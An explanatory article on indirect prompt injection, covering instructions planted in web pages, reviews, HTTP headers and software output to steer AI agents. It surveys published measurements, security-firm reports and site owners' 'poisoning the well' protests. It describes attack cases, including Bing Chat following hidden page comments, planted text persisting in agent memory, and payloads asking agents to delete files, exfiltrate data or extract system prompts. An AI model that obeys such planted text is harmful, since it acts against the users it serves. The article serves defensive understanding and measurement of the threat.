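# Instructions planted in public web content for AI agents to find

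## How text on a web page can give orders to an AI agent

A planted instruction is text that someone puts in public content, such as a web page, a product review or a code repository, to direct any AI system that later reads it. These systems are mostly AI agents, which combine a language model (a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation) with software that can fetch pages, use tools and take actions such as sending a message or making a purchase. People plant instructions for different reasons. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the public web, found site owners trying to keep their content out of AI products or to unmask automated visitors, and other people trying to improve their reputation with AI systems. The reader may be a chatbot answering a question or an agent running unattended on a schedule. Either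 can treat the planted text as an order because of how language models take in text.

### One stream of text

A language model works from a single stream of text, called its context. For an agent on a web task, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the agent's steps and the text of any page it has fetched. Software splits this stream into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the stream and repeats the calculation. It processes the user's request and a stranger's review on a fetched page in the same way.

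Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, a careless program pastes it into its own command, and the database runs the result. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text asking for approval, and the system treats it as an instruction instead of as material to evaluate.

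Developers try to keep outside text separate from the user's instructions. They wrap it in tags, train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in fetched material, and run separate programs that look for suspicious passages. These measures lower the risk, but the tags are text in the same stream, and the right wording or an odd context can overcome a trained preference. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with real powers that someone without those powers manages to steer. David C predicts that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and OpenAI has said something similar about AI browsers, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

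Because no firm border separates instructions from the other text a model reads, nothing guarantees that it will refuse a planted instruction. How often it refuses depends on its training, which has improved. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attack could be as simple as adding a direct command to a Wikipedia article, and models with no experience of hostile text would often follow it. Newer models follow such commands less often. In OpenAI's experience, the attacks that still work are more like the tricks fraudsters use on people, with a plausible story that gives the model a reason to act. Compliance rates, the share of trials in which a model follows a planted instruction, vary a good deal with the model and the format of the page.

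### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first referred to a user typing a message into a chatbot to override the developer's instructions or make the model reveal them. This is direct prompt injection, in which attackers talk to the target system themselves.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the second kind in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and named it indirect prompt injection. An outsider can write instructions into material that an application is likely to retrieve, and the application itself then brings them into the model's context. The user is now the victim instead of the attacker, and the attacker needs no account and no contact with the system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the same arrangement, with a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and gives the example of instructions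 in a review that an assistant finds while researching a holiday.

Greshake and colleagues distinguished active delivery, where the attacker sends the text to a target, for example by email, from passive delivery, where the attacker leaves it in a public place and waits for a system to retrieve it. Planting instructions on public web pages is passive delivery.

To show that the idea worked, the group built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it simulated search, email, an address book and a memory. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that let the model read whatever page the user had open. They put instructions in page comments, which browsers don't display, and the model followed them. They used local copies of the pages to keep the instructions off the public web. Bing Chat at the time ended a session if a user typed a known prompt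 for bypassing a model's restrictions, but the same kind of prompt was not blocked when it came from a page. In most cases the model then kept following the planted instruction for the rest of the conversation. The injection worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It depended heavily on the surrounding code and lost much of its effect in larger programs.

These demonstrations used prepared material and models that are now long out of date, and they included no success rates. They show that this kind of attack is possible, but not how often it works today.

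### A recipe among the reviews

Suppose a café buys flour and oil from a wholesaler, and the owner has an agent check the wholesaler's page at six each morning, read the new reviews and report any change in price, stock or quality. Somebody then posts a review that ends by asking any AI system reading the page to add a banana bread recipe to its answer. The wholesaler did not write this request and may never notice it.

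A new session starts on schedule at six, and the agent's software loads the task the owner saved weeks ago. The model follows the task and requests the page. Ordinary software fetches it, much as a browser would, and receives the page's code as one file containing both the supplier's text and the customers' reviews.

Raw page code is long and mostly layout, so many agents convert it to a shorter format, such as plain text. A human visitor sees the supplier's description at the top and the reviews lower down, in boxes, with names and stars. Most of that disappears in plain text, where only a line break may separate the supplier's delivery terms from the reviewer's line after them. Khodayari and colleagues gave models the same kind of planted text in four page formats and found that the models complied less when the format preserved the page's structure. Conversion also affects which text reaches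 the model, since some formats keep text that a browser never shows to people. Web page authors aimed such text at search engines long before language models existed.

The converted page now enters the context, after the developer's instructions and the owner's task. The model then generates its report token by token. It may report the prices and leave out the recipe, mention that one review contains a request aimed at AI systems, or end the report with a list of bananas, flour and sugar. The outcome depends on the model's training, the wording of the review, the rest of the context and, to some extent, chance. The task is difficult because the owner asked the model to take the reviews into account, so it has to use what the reviewer wrote about the flour while ignoring what the same reviewer wrote about the recipe.

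If the model goes along with the request, the owner opens a stock report with a recipe at the bottom. Nothing else happens, because the model produced only text. Many agents can also send emails or place orders. To do this, the model writes a tool call, a structured line that the surrounding software carries out as a command. If the owner had also let the agent reorder flour, a request in a review could have affected the order in the same way that it added the recipe.

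### Four conditions for harm

A planted instruction that asks for something harmful does damage only if four conditions hold together:

1. The text reaches the model.
2. The model obeys it.
3. The agent has the power to do what the text asks.
4. Nobody stops it, whether a person or a separate piece of software.

OpenAI uses a shorter version, in which an attacker needs a "source", meaning a way to influence the system, and a "sink", meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting. These correspond to reach and power. The company's description of its own defences covers the other two. Most attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to get the assistant to send private information to an outsider, and the model refuses in most of the cases it knows of. When the model complies, another mechanism detects that information from the conversation is about to leave, and either asks the user to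 confirm or blocks the transfer.

Since no one can fully control whether an agent obeys planted instructions, David C focuses on limiting what it has the power to do. The article cites a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Strangers who write reviews have no right to order flour on the café's account, so an agent that has just read their reviews should not have it either. The rule is simple and does not depend on spotting the planted line. However, it also prevents the agent from reading the reviews and then reordering accordingly, which is just what the owner would like it to do.

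Keeping the conditions separate also prevents the common mistake of treating either a count of planted texts on the web or a laboratory test of compliance as a measure of harm by itself. The count helps show whether such text could reach a model, and the test helps show whether a model would obey it.

### When nobody is reading along

Some agents are meant to work while the user watches. In November 2025, OpenAI described a "Watch Mode" for the agent in Atlas, a browser it has since retired. On sensitive sites, the agent paused if the user moved away from the tab. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* calls the user's active supervision the most important protection. It advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended task.

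An unattended agent runs on a schedule or when an event triggers it, with nobody reading along. Someone who plants an instruction for such agents doesn't need to know who will read it or when. A search chatbot reads a planted page only if a user asks a question that leads to it, while a scheduled agent returns to the page without being asked. An instruction planted in a review can also reach an agent that its owner sets up months later.

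An agent may also read the same page many times. If, for illustration, a model had a 1% chance of obeying a certain line each time it read it, and the readings were independent, the chance that it would obey at least once in *n* readings would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 26% for a month of daily checks and 82% for a week of hourly ones. But the readings are probably not independent, because a model tends to respond the same way to the same words. The true figure could therefore stay close to 1% for months and then jump when the agent's maker switches to a different model.

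A planted instruction can take effect more than once if an agent keeps notes. Greshake and colleagues got their mock assistant to store part of a planted instruction in its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, and then it followed the instruction again. Some current agents carry information from one run to the next, but the 2023 experiment cannot show how they would respond.

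Finally, no user is watching when the agent gives an odd answer. Someone chatting with an assistant about flour would notice an answer about banana bread at once and could end the session. The café owner finds it hours later, after the agent has completed any action, or never sees it if the agent sends a message only when it has news.

Products of this kind reached ordinary subscribers in 2025. In January, OpenAI launched Tasks, which let ChatGPT act at set times (Fortune, 2025). Citron (2025) announced Google's equivalent on 6 June in *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app*. Anthropic added scheduled browser tasks to Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, on 24 November 2025, and scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for office work, on 25 February 2026 (*Release notes*). OpenAI released a rebuilt version of its scheduled tasks on 17 June 2026, with monitoring tasks that search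 the web and notify the user only when they find something worth reporting (*ChatGPT release notes*). The current rules are in two undated help pages, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, and in Google's page on Gemini Agent.

| Product | What starts a run | What happens when an action needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks (OpenAI) | A schedule, at most hourly on paid plans, or an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | The task pauses until the user reviews it |
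| Claude Cowork scheduled tasks (Anthropic) | An hourly, daily, weekday or weekly schedule, or the user on demand | The task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool |
| Gemini scheduled actions with Gemini Agent (Google) | A schedule | Some browser tasks may require confirmation first |

Since 7 July 2026, Anthropic's Cowork has been able to run tasks with none of the user's devices online. Developers can do the same with their own agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces deployments that start a new session for each scheduled run.

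The newest products run continuously instead of on a schedule. Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026), and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) says it keeps working when the laptop is closed or the phone is locked. On 29 September OpenAI began rolling out "dots", always-on agents that each have a cloud computer, and on the same day let changes in a connected app start an automation. Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, which it describes as a proactive agent, on 21 October. With event triggers, an outsider may not have to wait for the next scheduled visit, because an incoming email or a proposed code change can start the run.

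The makers still involve a person, but have moved that person's role from watching the agent to approving its actions, and users can often choose how much they have to approve. Since June 2026, ChatGPT's settings have ranged from asking every time before it uses a connected app to asking only before important changes. In Claude in Chrome, a user can approve a plan once and let the agent carry out all of it without further questions.

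Approval also covers only some of what a planted instruction can ask for. OpenAI requires it only for steps such as sending a message or changing outside data. Writing a report doesn't require it, so the recipe would reach the café owner without any prompt for permission. OpenAI's 2025 explanation also describes an apartment listing with text planted to make an assistant recommend it regardless of what the user wants. Making that recommendation requires no approval either, and to the user it looks like any other.

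## Three views of how serious the problem is

People who study or write planted instructions disagree about how serious the problem is. Several security companies say attackers already use them. Google's threat intelligence team and Khodayari et al. consider the instructions real but mostly crude, and think the problem could get worse. Many site owners who plant them see them as a fair response to companies that copy their pages without permission.

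### A weapon already in use

In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Kaleli, Farooqi and colleagues at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, accept that most earlier cases were petty, such as job applicants asking screening software to hire them or site owners asking scrapers to leave. They see a shift in a scam advertisement that Unit 42 reported in December 2025, because someone with a criminal aim had put real work into the text. The page held two dozen hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. They conclude that planted instructions are now "actively weaponized".

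This argument doesn't depend on a high success rate. Browsers, search engines, support bots and security scanners all pass web pages to language models, so one page can reach many systems without extra effort from its author.

Forcepoint, another security company, made a similar case in April. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live pages with instructions for stealing access keys, taking payments and deleting files, among other things. One page gave an exact sum and each step of the payment. Sewani took this as a sign that the author meant it for immediate use and not as a probe. Sewani also found similar wording on different sites and inferred that their authors share organised tools.

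The best evidence of hostile intent comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July. Zscaler found fake software documentation and a fake copy of a cryptocurrency service, both designed to rank well in searches so that agents looking for help would find them. The copy used a lookalike address, so it can't be explained as a site owner's attempt to protect a blog. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

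This evidence shows what the people planting instructions want much better than it shows what they achieve. Unit 42 explains that defenders can rarely see which attempts succeed, so it grades each case by the harm it would do if it worked. It knew of no confirmed case in which the advertising trick had fooled a reviewer in actual use. Sewani concludes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the evidence is only the pages themselves, with no record of an agent acting on any of them. Zscaler showed some models making payments and calls this "measurable real-world impact", but it ran its own agent in a sealed test environment with no real money.

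These companies all sell protection. Palo Alto Networks lists its products and its incident response team near the top of the article, Sewani closes by saying that Forcepoint blocks the pages, and Zscaler ends with the name under which its platform detects them. Forcepoint's later explainer, *prompt injection attacks*, goes further than Sewani's headline and calls the ten payloads "working attacks". Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, also warned of a "hostile web" for unattended agents in *The page your agent scrapes is now an attack surface* in September 2026, and invited readers to a company event on the subject. The firms published enough detail for others to check that the pages exist, but none of them would gain much from finding the pages harmless.

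### Real, but mostly crude

In *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google examined what real attackers are trying to do. They searched Common Crawl, a public web archive with two to three billion pages per snapshot, for well-known phrases, had Gemini sort the matches by intent and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI systems out and a small number of malicious instructions. Security researchers had published far better methods of stealing data in 2025, but the team did not find significant numbers of attackers using them.

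Google and Unit 42 both describe pages that tell an agent to delete files or data, but they judge these pages quite differently. Unit 42 puts such requests in its most severe class because of what they would destroy. Google's team thought that the simple ones it saw were unlikely to succeed and that most came from site authors running experiments or playing pranks. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to rate an instruction by the damage it would do if an agent obeyed it or by the damage it is likely to do.

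Google does not expect the lull to last. It reasons that attackers weigh cost against benefit, and that until recently these attacks were difficult and the hijacked systems often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents are now more capable, which makes them better targets, and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs. Google also measured a 32% rise in the malicious category over three months but did not say how many pages that represented.

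Khodayari and colleagues, whose survey also appeared in April, call the practice "not yet a dominant threat". They reject both the idea that planted text can already control web agents and the idea that it is noise. Most of what they found would at most disrupt or degrade an AI system's work. But the same wordings recur across sites and stay up for months, so even a low success rate could add up, and a single bad summary could do harm in hiring or customer support. They also point out that most of the text is static and that its writers could later tailor it to particular agents.

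A stronger version of this view is that the trick no longer works. Myriam Jessier, a consultant on search engine optimisation (SEO, getting pages to rank well), wrote in Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* (2025) that "Models outgrew the tricks". In this view, developers now mark outside text as less trustworthy and scan it for telltale phrases, so models treat hidden commands as ordinary words. Jessier gave ChatGPT and Perplexity a blog post containing a hidden command and saw no effect on their summaries.

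That evidence covers one familiar command and two products, which is thin support for a claim about models in general. Jessier also conceded that hidden text still seemed to work on some software for reviewing academic papers. Later trials by Khodayari and colleagues and by Zscaler found a few models that complied. Jessier does not seem to have publicly repeated or withdrawn the claim since. The trade publication Search Engine Journal, however, now describes a shift from prompts that ask for favourable words to prompts that trigger actions, and cites an August 2025 demonstration by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair that used calendar invitations and emails.

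People who hold this view have interests too. Google makes Gemini and wants people to trust agents, so it benefits if attacks are crude today. It also uses the post to advertise its defences, which matter more if attacks are about to improve. Jessier advises clients on honest ways to be visible to AI systems, and that advice is worth more if the easy tricks have stopped working. Search Engine Land belongs to Semrush, which sells marketing software. Khodayari and colleagues, an independent researcher and three academics, don't promote a product in their paper, although researchers also gain when what they measured turns out to matter.

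### What the press made of Google's findings

Some news reports made Google's cautious findings sound like the security companies' view. Four days after Google's post, AI News (2026), whose publisher also promotes AI trade shows, said that public pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. The researchers had reported text on pages and had not identified any hijacked company agents. The article also described a hypothetical recruiter's agent that reads a candidate's website and emails out the staff directory. That scenario is not in Google's post, where the example of attempted data theft is a website author's experiment.

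A week later Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had both reported attacks "now being executed against production AI systems". Forcepoint came close to claiming this in its conclusion, but Google did not. Freestone treated evidence that text could reach a model as evidence that models had obeyed it and acted.

Other outlets were more careful. SecurityWeek's headline, *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, included both parts of the finding. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* began by describing a web filling up with "traps", but later reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

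The labels for these cases also changed. Forcepoint's ten cases include a personal site with a hidden paragraph that asks AI systems to credit a named person, suggest contacting them about consulting work and mention cows. The site's owner most likely wrote that paragraph, but Sewani treats it as an attack on the AI systems that read the site, and Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* attributes the instructions Forcepoint found to hackers.

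### Site owners answering back

Eric Bailey wrote the blog post that Jessier tested, and explains its hidden text in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*. Bailey had learned that OpenAI had collected the blog's contents without asking. Site owners usually use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers what to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it, and Bailey considers it a social contract that AI companies have knowingly broken. Blocking crawlers by network address requires constant updates because the addresses keep changing. So Bailey proposed ending each post with a hidden request that any model print the same word an enormous number of times.

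Bailey hoped to make the copying less worthwhile. If enough people planted similar text, Bailey reasoned, scraped text would become less reliable, and AI companies might have to ask permission first. Bailey compares this with the Luddites, who broke machines as a deliberate protest, but acknowledges that the text might not work, that safeguards might already exist, and that one blog would have little effect.

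Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* shows how such text spreads. The blogger had tried blocking crawlers, then learned from Bailey and another developer that some do not identify themselves and that new ones keep appearing. The blogger adopted Bailey's idea and asked for a sea shanty instead. Bloggers who copy one another would produce the same wording on unrelated sites, so shared wording alone does not point to the organised tools that Sewani suspects.

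Automated traffic also costs some site owners money. In *webspace invaders*, Matthias Ott describes a small site on shared hosting that received so much of it that the hosting company took emergency measures. But some critics of AI companies don't want to fight all their crawlers. Manton Reece, replying to the web developer Jeremy Keith's call to resist AI bots in *Dark forest of the web* (2024), asked whether it would be enough to limit the spread of poor AI-written material.

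Owners who plant an instruction can't aim it only at the company they object to. A crawler gathering training data reads it, and so does an agent checking the page for one customer. Andrew Nesbitt describes an example in *protestware for coding agents* (2026). In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programs, released a version that prints an instruction for coding agents to delete the developer's jqwik tests and code. The maintainer, who considers generative AI unethical, warned of this in the release notes and called it "openly communicated resistance". The tool erases the line from the screen when a person is watching, and any work lost would belong to the developer, not to an AI company.

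Site owners stand to gain control over their work, lower hosting costs and attention for their cause. They also have a reason to call planted text self-defence when its victims would call it sabotage. Khodayari and colleagues found that crawlers and scrapers are its main targets, which fits the owners' claim of self-defence, but the researchers do not blame only one side. They would like sites to be able to set enforceable terms for AI systems without attacking them.

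### Five questions that separate the views

The holders do not all address the same points, so some of these answers are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | If attackers already use it as a weapon | If it is real but crude | If owners are answering back |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is there, and whose is it? | A growing amount, much of it on malicious sites | A measurable amount from many kinds of author, with a small malicious part | Mostly owners' text on their own sites |
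| Are its authors attackers? | Often, and some are organised | A few are | Mostly not |
| Do agents obey? | Often enough to make attacks worthwhile | Seldom, or never in the stronger version | Perhaps, and owners would try even if unsure |
| Does it pay? | Yes, through fraud and theft | Little so far, but more as agents improve | Money is not the aim |
| Would tracking origin stop it? | It would help against impostors | It would help a little, alongside better models | No, because the owner is the true source |

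Knowing whose site the text is on isn't enough to identify the attackers. The operator of a scam page writes on their own site, just as Bailey did. The Unit 42 article itself opens with a harmless planted instruction, a notice that AI agents should treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

Whether agents obey is the easiest of the five to test, but the security companies and Google could both accept that agents rarely obey. They would still disagree about how many agents read each page and what those agents can do.

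In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares manipulating AI assistants to search engine optimization and predicts that it will be "big business". A firm may profit by getting an assistant to recommend it, without needing access to anyone's money or files.

Provenance, a record of who produced a text and whether anyone has since altered it, would be most useful against impostors. In Zscaler's test, no model accepted the fake cryptocurrency site when it also had the real one for comparison. But *protestware for coding agents* points out that jqwik's provenance was sound, because the legitimate maintainer had written the line and released it through the normal process.

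## How much planted text there is and what it asks for

Planted instructions are rare on the open web. In the largest published count, about 8 pages in a million contained one, and about 11 hosts in a million had at least one such page. (A host is a single named server address, and a large organisation may use several.) The true figures are probably higher, because researchers can search only for wording they already know. Most of the text they found is meant to spoil an AI system's output or keep the system away from a site's content, and very little is meant to steal anything.

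### Searching 1.2 billion pages

The count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. Common Crawl stores a snapshot as a long series of files, which the team assigned in turn to 50 parallel processes that each read up to 25 million page addresses. The sample should therefore resemble the snapshot as a whole. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24,834,442 hosts and took about four weeks to collect.

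The team searched for 3,963 phrases typical of attempts to redirect a model. It took a first set from research papers, company reports and public demonstrations, then produced variants by swapping in other verbs, targets and roles. The team used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for every phrase in a single pass through a page, because detectors based on machine learning would have been too slow for so many pages.

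Common Crawl yielded 27,860 matches on 999 hosts. After checking them, the team kept 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which gives these rates:

- 9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million
- 285 ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 hosts per million

At that rate, a full snapshot of two to three billion pages would hold roughly 16,000 to 24,000 affected pages. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a blogger's close reading of the paper, considers an agent that fetches 20,000 random pages a day. That agent would fetch an affected page about once every six days.

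Few agents read pages at random. Khodayari's team found lower rates of planted text on the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates on those ranked below 100,000th. Even among fairly popular sites, rates were elevated for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services, but low for banking and air travel. An agent that checks job advertisements probably encounters more planted text than one that compares air fares.

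### Most matches are false alarms

A page that contains a well-known injection phrase is often just discussing it. In Google's early experiments, most matches came from research papers, educational posts and security articles, so Google had Gemini sort the matches before people reviewed them. Gemini judged the intent of each passage and whether the passage fitted the rest of the page.

Khodayari and colleagues had people judge the matches, but first used software to group those with the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page, so that a reviewer could assess a repeated pattern once. Reviewers began with a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn the common harmless types, such as tutorials and code examples. They then opened representative pages in a browser and reviewed the remaining cases one by one. A match counted only if the text gave an instruction to an automated system,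 rather than quoting or explaining one. In Common Crawl, they rejected 57% of the matches, which left 714 of the 999 hosts with none.

The researchers did not review matches in HTTP headers, the information a server sends with a page that browsers do not display. They accepted all of these matches as genuine, reasoning that such phrases are very unlikely to appear in a header by accident. That is plausible, but headers contain about half of all the instances in the paper. As trackr.live points out, this means the largest group was checked the least, and some of it could come from test servers or copied configurations.

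### The larger total of 15,387

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, about 15,400 instances, next to the 1.2 billion addresses and 24.8 million hosts. The exact total is 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, and it includes results from two other sources, Censys and Shodan. These search engines find servers by scanning network addresses, so they can reach servers that no web page links to.

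The researchers asked Censys and Shodan only for records that matched their phrases, and confirmed 3,312 of the 3,346 they received. These records add variety to the collection but can't show how common planted text is, because nobody counted the servers without it. Dividing 2,042 hosts by 24.8 million would give 82 per million, about seven times the rate in Common Crawl alone.

The extra sources also affect how common headers appear to be. In the combined total, headers carry 7,887 instances (51%) on more than 1,600 hosts. Common Crawl had only 285 affected hosts of any kind, so at least 1,300 of the header hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan. The paper doesn't give a separate header figure for Common Crawl, but its totals imply that headers carry between 38% and 65% of Common Crawl's instances. The low end assumes that every confirmed record from the other two sources was a header,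 which would leave 4,575 header instances in Common Crawl, and the high end assumes that none was.

The same sentence may appear on about half of the 2,042 hosts. One header field appears 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts, and a request to repeat a fixed string endlessly appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. These are probably the same text. A configuration copied from server to server would produce this pattern.

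### What the texts ask for

Khodayari's team sorted all 15,387 instances by purpose. Software clustered texts with similar meanings, and two researchers read each cluster and gave it one or more labels. Because a text can have several labels, the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system's work | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
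| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Unmask automated visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive texts ask for useless output, such as random numbers, repeated nonsense or far too much text. Only 157, on 24 hosts, contain something like a command to delete files or a database. The researchers class the whole category as offensive, but most hosts with disruptive text also have protective text. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have text labelled as disruptive and 1,795 have text labelled as protective, so at least 1,617 have both. Much of the "offensive" text is therefore on sites that also tell AI systems to leave personal data or copyrighted work alone, and both instructions may often be in the same sentence.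 Because of this overlap, the 57.8% is a poor estimate of how many authors are attackers.

Texts meant to detect bots usually ask an AI system to include a certain word in its reply. Another 598 texts, found on 41 pages, are honeypots, which ask the system to contact an outside address or do something else that reveals it is an AI. In the reputation category, 1,040 instances promote content or a product, 542 ask for a citation, 502 ask for a positive review and 48 praise a job candidate. Of the 13 attempts to extract secrets, nine ask for the developer's standing instructions and four ask for other confidential material.

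The researchers also inferred which AI systems each kind of text was meant for. Protective text, tests for bots and most of the rubbish are for crawlers and data scrapers. Reputation texts are mostly for AI search and summaries, but those that praise job candidates are for screening software. Some application forms contain tests for agents that fill them in for applicants. The few attempts to extract secrets or run commands mainly suit customer-support bots, which may have access to customer records and internal systems. The paper does not count instances by intended system, which for many short texts could only be guessed.

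The team also reports that 99% of the instances tell the model to drop its current task. Many of the search phrases are themselves such commands, so the search was bound to find them, and the figure is weak evidence about the web in general.

### Who controls the page and who can see the text

Across all three sources, 78.4% of the instances (80.6% in Common Crawl) are first-party content, meaning they are in parts of a site that its operator controls. Another 20.1% are in material that other people placed on a platform, such as job or marketplace listings, and 1.4% are in user interactions such as comments. The review in the café example would probably belong to this last group, which has only about 215 instances.

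The site's owner did not necessarily write the text that the researchers labelled first-party. trackr.live notes that an intruder, a plugin or an advertising script could have added it. Still, the label makes it unlikely that most of the text they found came from strangers' comments, at least on the kinds of site that Common Crawl covers.

Hardly any of the planted text is meant for people to read. About 70% is in headers, code comments and other places that browsers never display. The other 4,608 instances are in the part of a page that browsers render, so Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in January 2026 to check whether visitors would see the text. Of the instances they still found, styling hid 2,703 (92%) and 236 were visible. The rest were gone or on pages that would not load.

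The test for hidden text was fairly broad. It counted any text whose contrast with its background fell below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, though many people can read somewhat fainter text. It also compared a text's position with the area on screen, so it might have counted some footers that a visitor could scroll to. These choices probably raise the hidden share a little, but they don't affect the 70% that browsers never display.

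### Repeated wording

Many of the instances differ by only a few words. The researchers replaced numbers and other variable parts with placeholders and grouped texts that shared most of their remaining words, which left 363 templates. Of these, 54 account for 95% of all instances and 144 appear only once. The most common template is a request for a list of random numbers, which appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

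The team sees this as a sign that the practice is becoming routine, though it found no evidence of coordination. A simpler explanation for several of the biggest templates is that one site can put a template near the top of the list by adding the same line to every page. Five of the ten most common templates appear on only one or two hosts each, and those five make up 28% of all instances. In Common Crawl, an affected host has 42 instances on average, and the highest count for any host in the study was 2,180. The random-number request and the endlessly repeated string have spread more widely.

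The rate per host is a better guide to how many people plant instructions than the rate per page, because a single job board could raise or lower the page count by thousands.

### How old the text is

To find out how long the texts had been online, the team looked up the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. For each page, it looked for a copy made within a week of each of three earlier dates.

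| Before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had planted text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

About two thirds of the archived pages already had planted text a year earlier, so most of it is not a reaction to the agents launched during 2025. But these figures can't show how long planted text usually lasts, because the sample includes only text that was still online in October 2025.

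A made-up example shows how far the count from a single search can fall below the total for a year. Suppose 900 texts stay online for years, and another 100 appear each month and disappear at the end of it. A search in October finds 1,000 texts, 90% of which were online a year earlier. Over the twelve months ending that October, 2,100 different texts were online, and 1,200 of them lasted only a month.

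Measuring survival requires following a fixed set of texts over time. The browser check in January 2026 did this for about three months, though its purpose was to test visibility. Of the 4,608 texts in the displayed part of pages, 1,583 (34%) were gone. Some had been in job listings that had closed or in forms that had changed. A few sites may also have shown the automated browser a different page, although the researchers reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser window to check for that.

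The check three months back found 7% missing, and the check three months forward found 34%. These results should be similar if the amount of planted text was steady, but the two checks covered different material. The forward check left out headers, which a server may keep sending for years, and the backward check left out pages with no archived copy, which are often new or short-lived. Text inside ordinary pages seems to come and go faster than you would expect from the 65.8% figure.

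### Google's rise and Unit 42's shares

The October 2025 figures, which Khodayari repeated in a conference talk in September 2026, are still the newest full count of this kind. The only published measurement of change over time is Google's, which found a 32% rise in malicious text between two later snapshots, November 2025 and February 2026. That is not enough to establish a trend, because Google gave no page counts. The rise could easily be due to chance if it was from 25 pages to 33, but not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. Even a rise that large could mislead if most of the new pages belonged to one site.

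Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks also published shares without a total, based on telemetry, the data its security products collect as they run. The three largest categories by intent were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The moderation figure is from the article's text, and the chart's description gives 5.5%. The text and chart also differ on the share of planted text inside the attributes of page code, with 19.8% in the text and 18.6% in the chart. The text's figures are probably right, because the intent categories then add up to 99.5% instead of 95.5%, and the categories in the other breakdown add up to 100% instead of 98.8%.

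Unit 42's collection looks much more dangerous than the one from Khodayari's team. Destructive requests make up 14.2% of Unit 42's collection, while commands to delete things or run code make up about 1% of the team's. Some of the gap must come from how each group collected its material. A security company's products are built to detect threats, whereas Khodayari's team counted every match, including thousands of near-identical requests for random numbers. Unit 42 does not say whether its percentages count pages or separate texts, and its list of affected sites has only 16 entries. If the total behind the percentages is small, a few pages could change them substantially.

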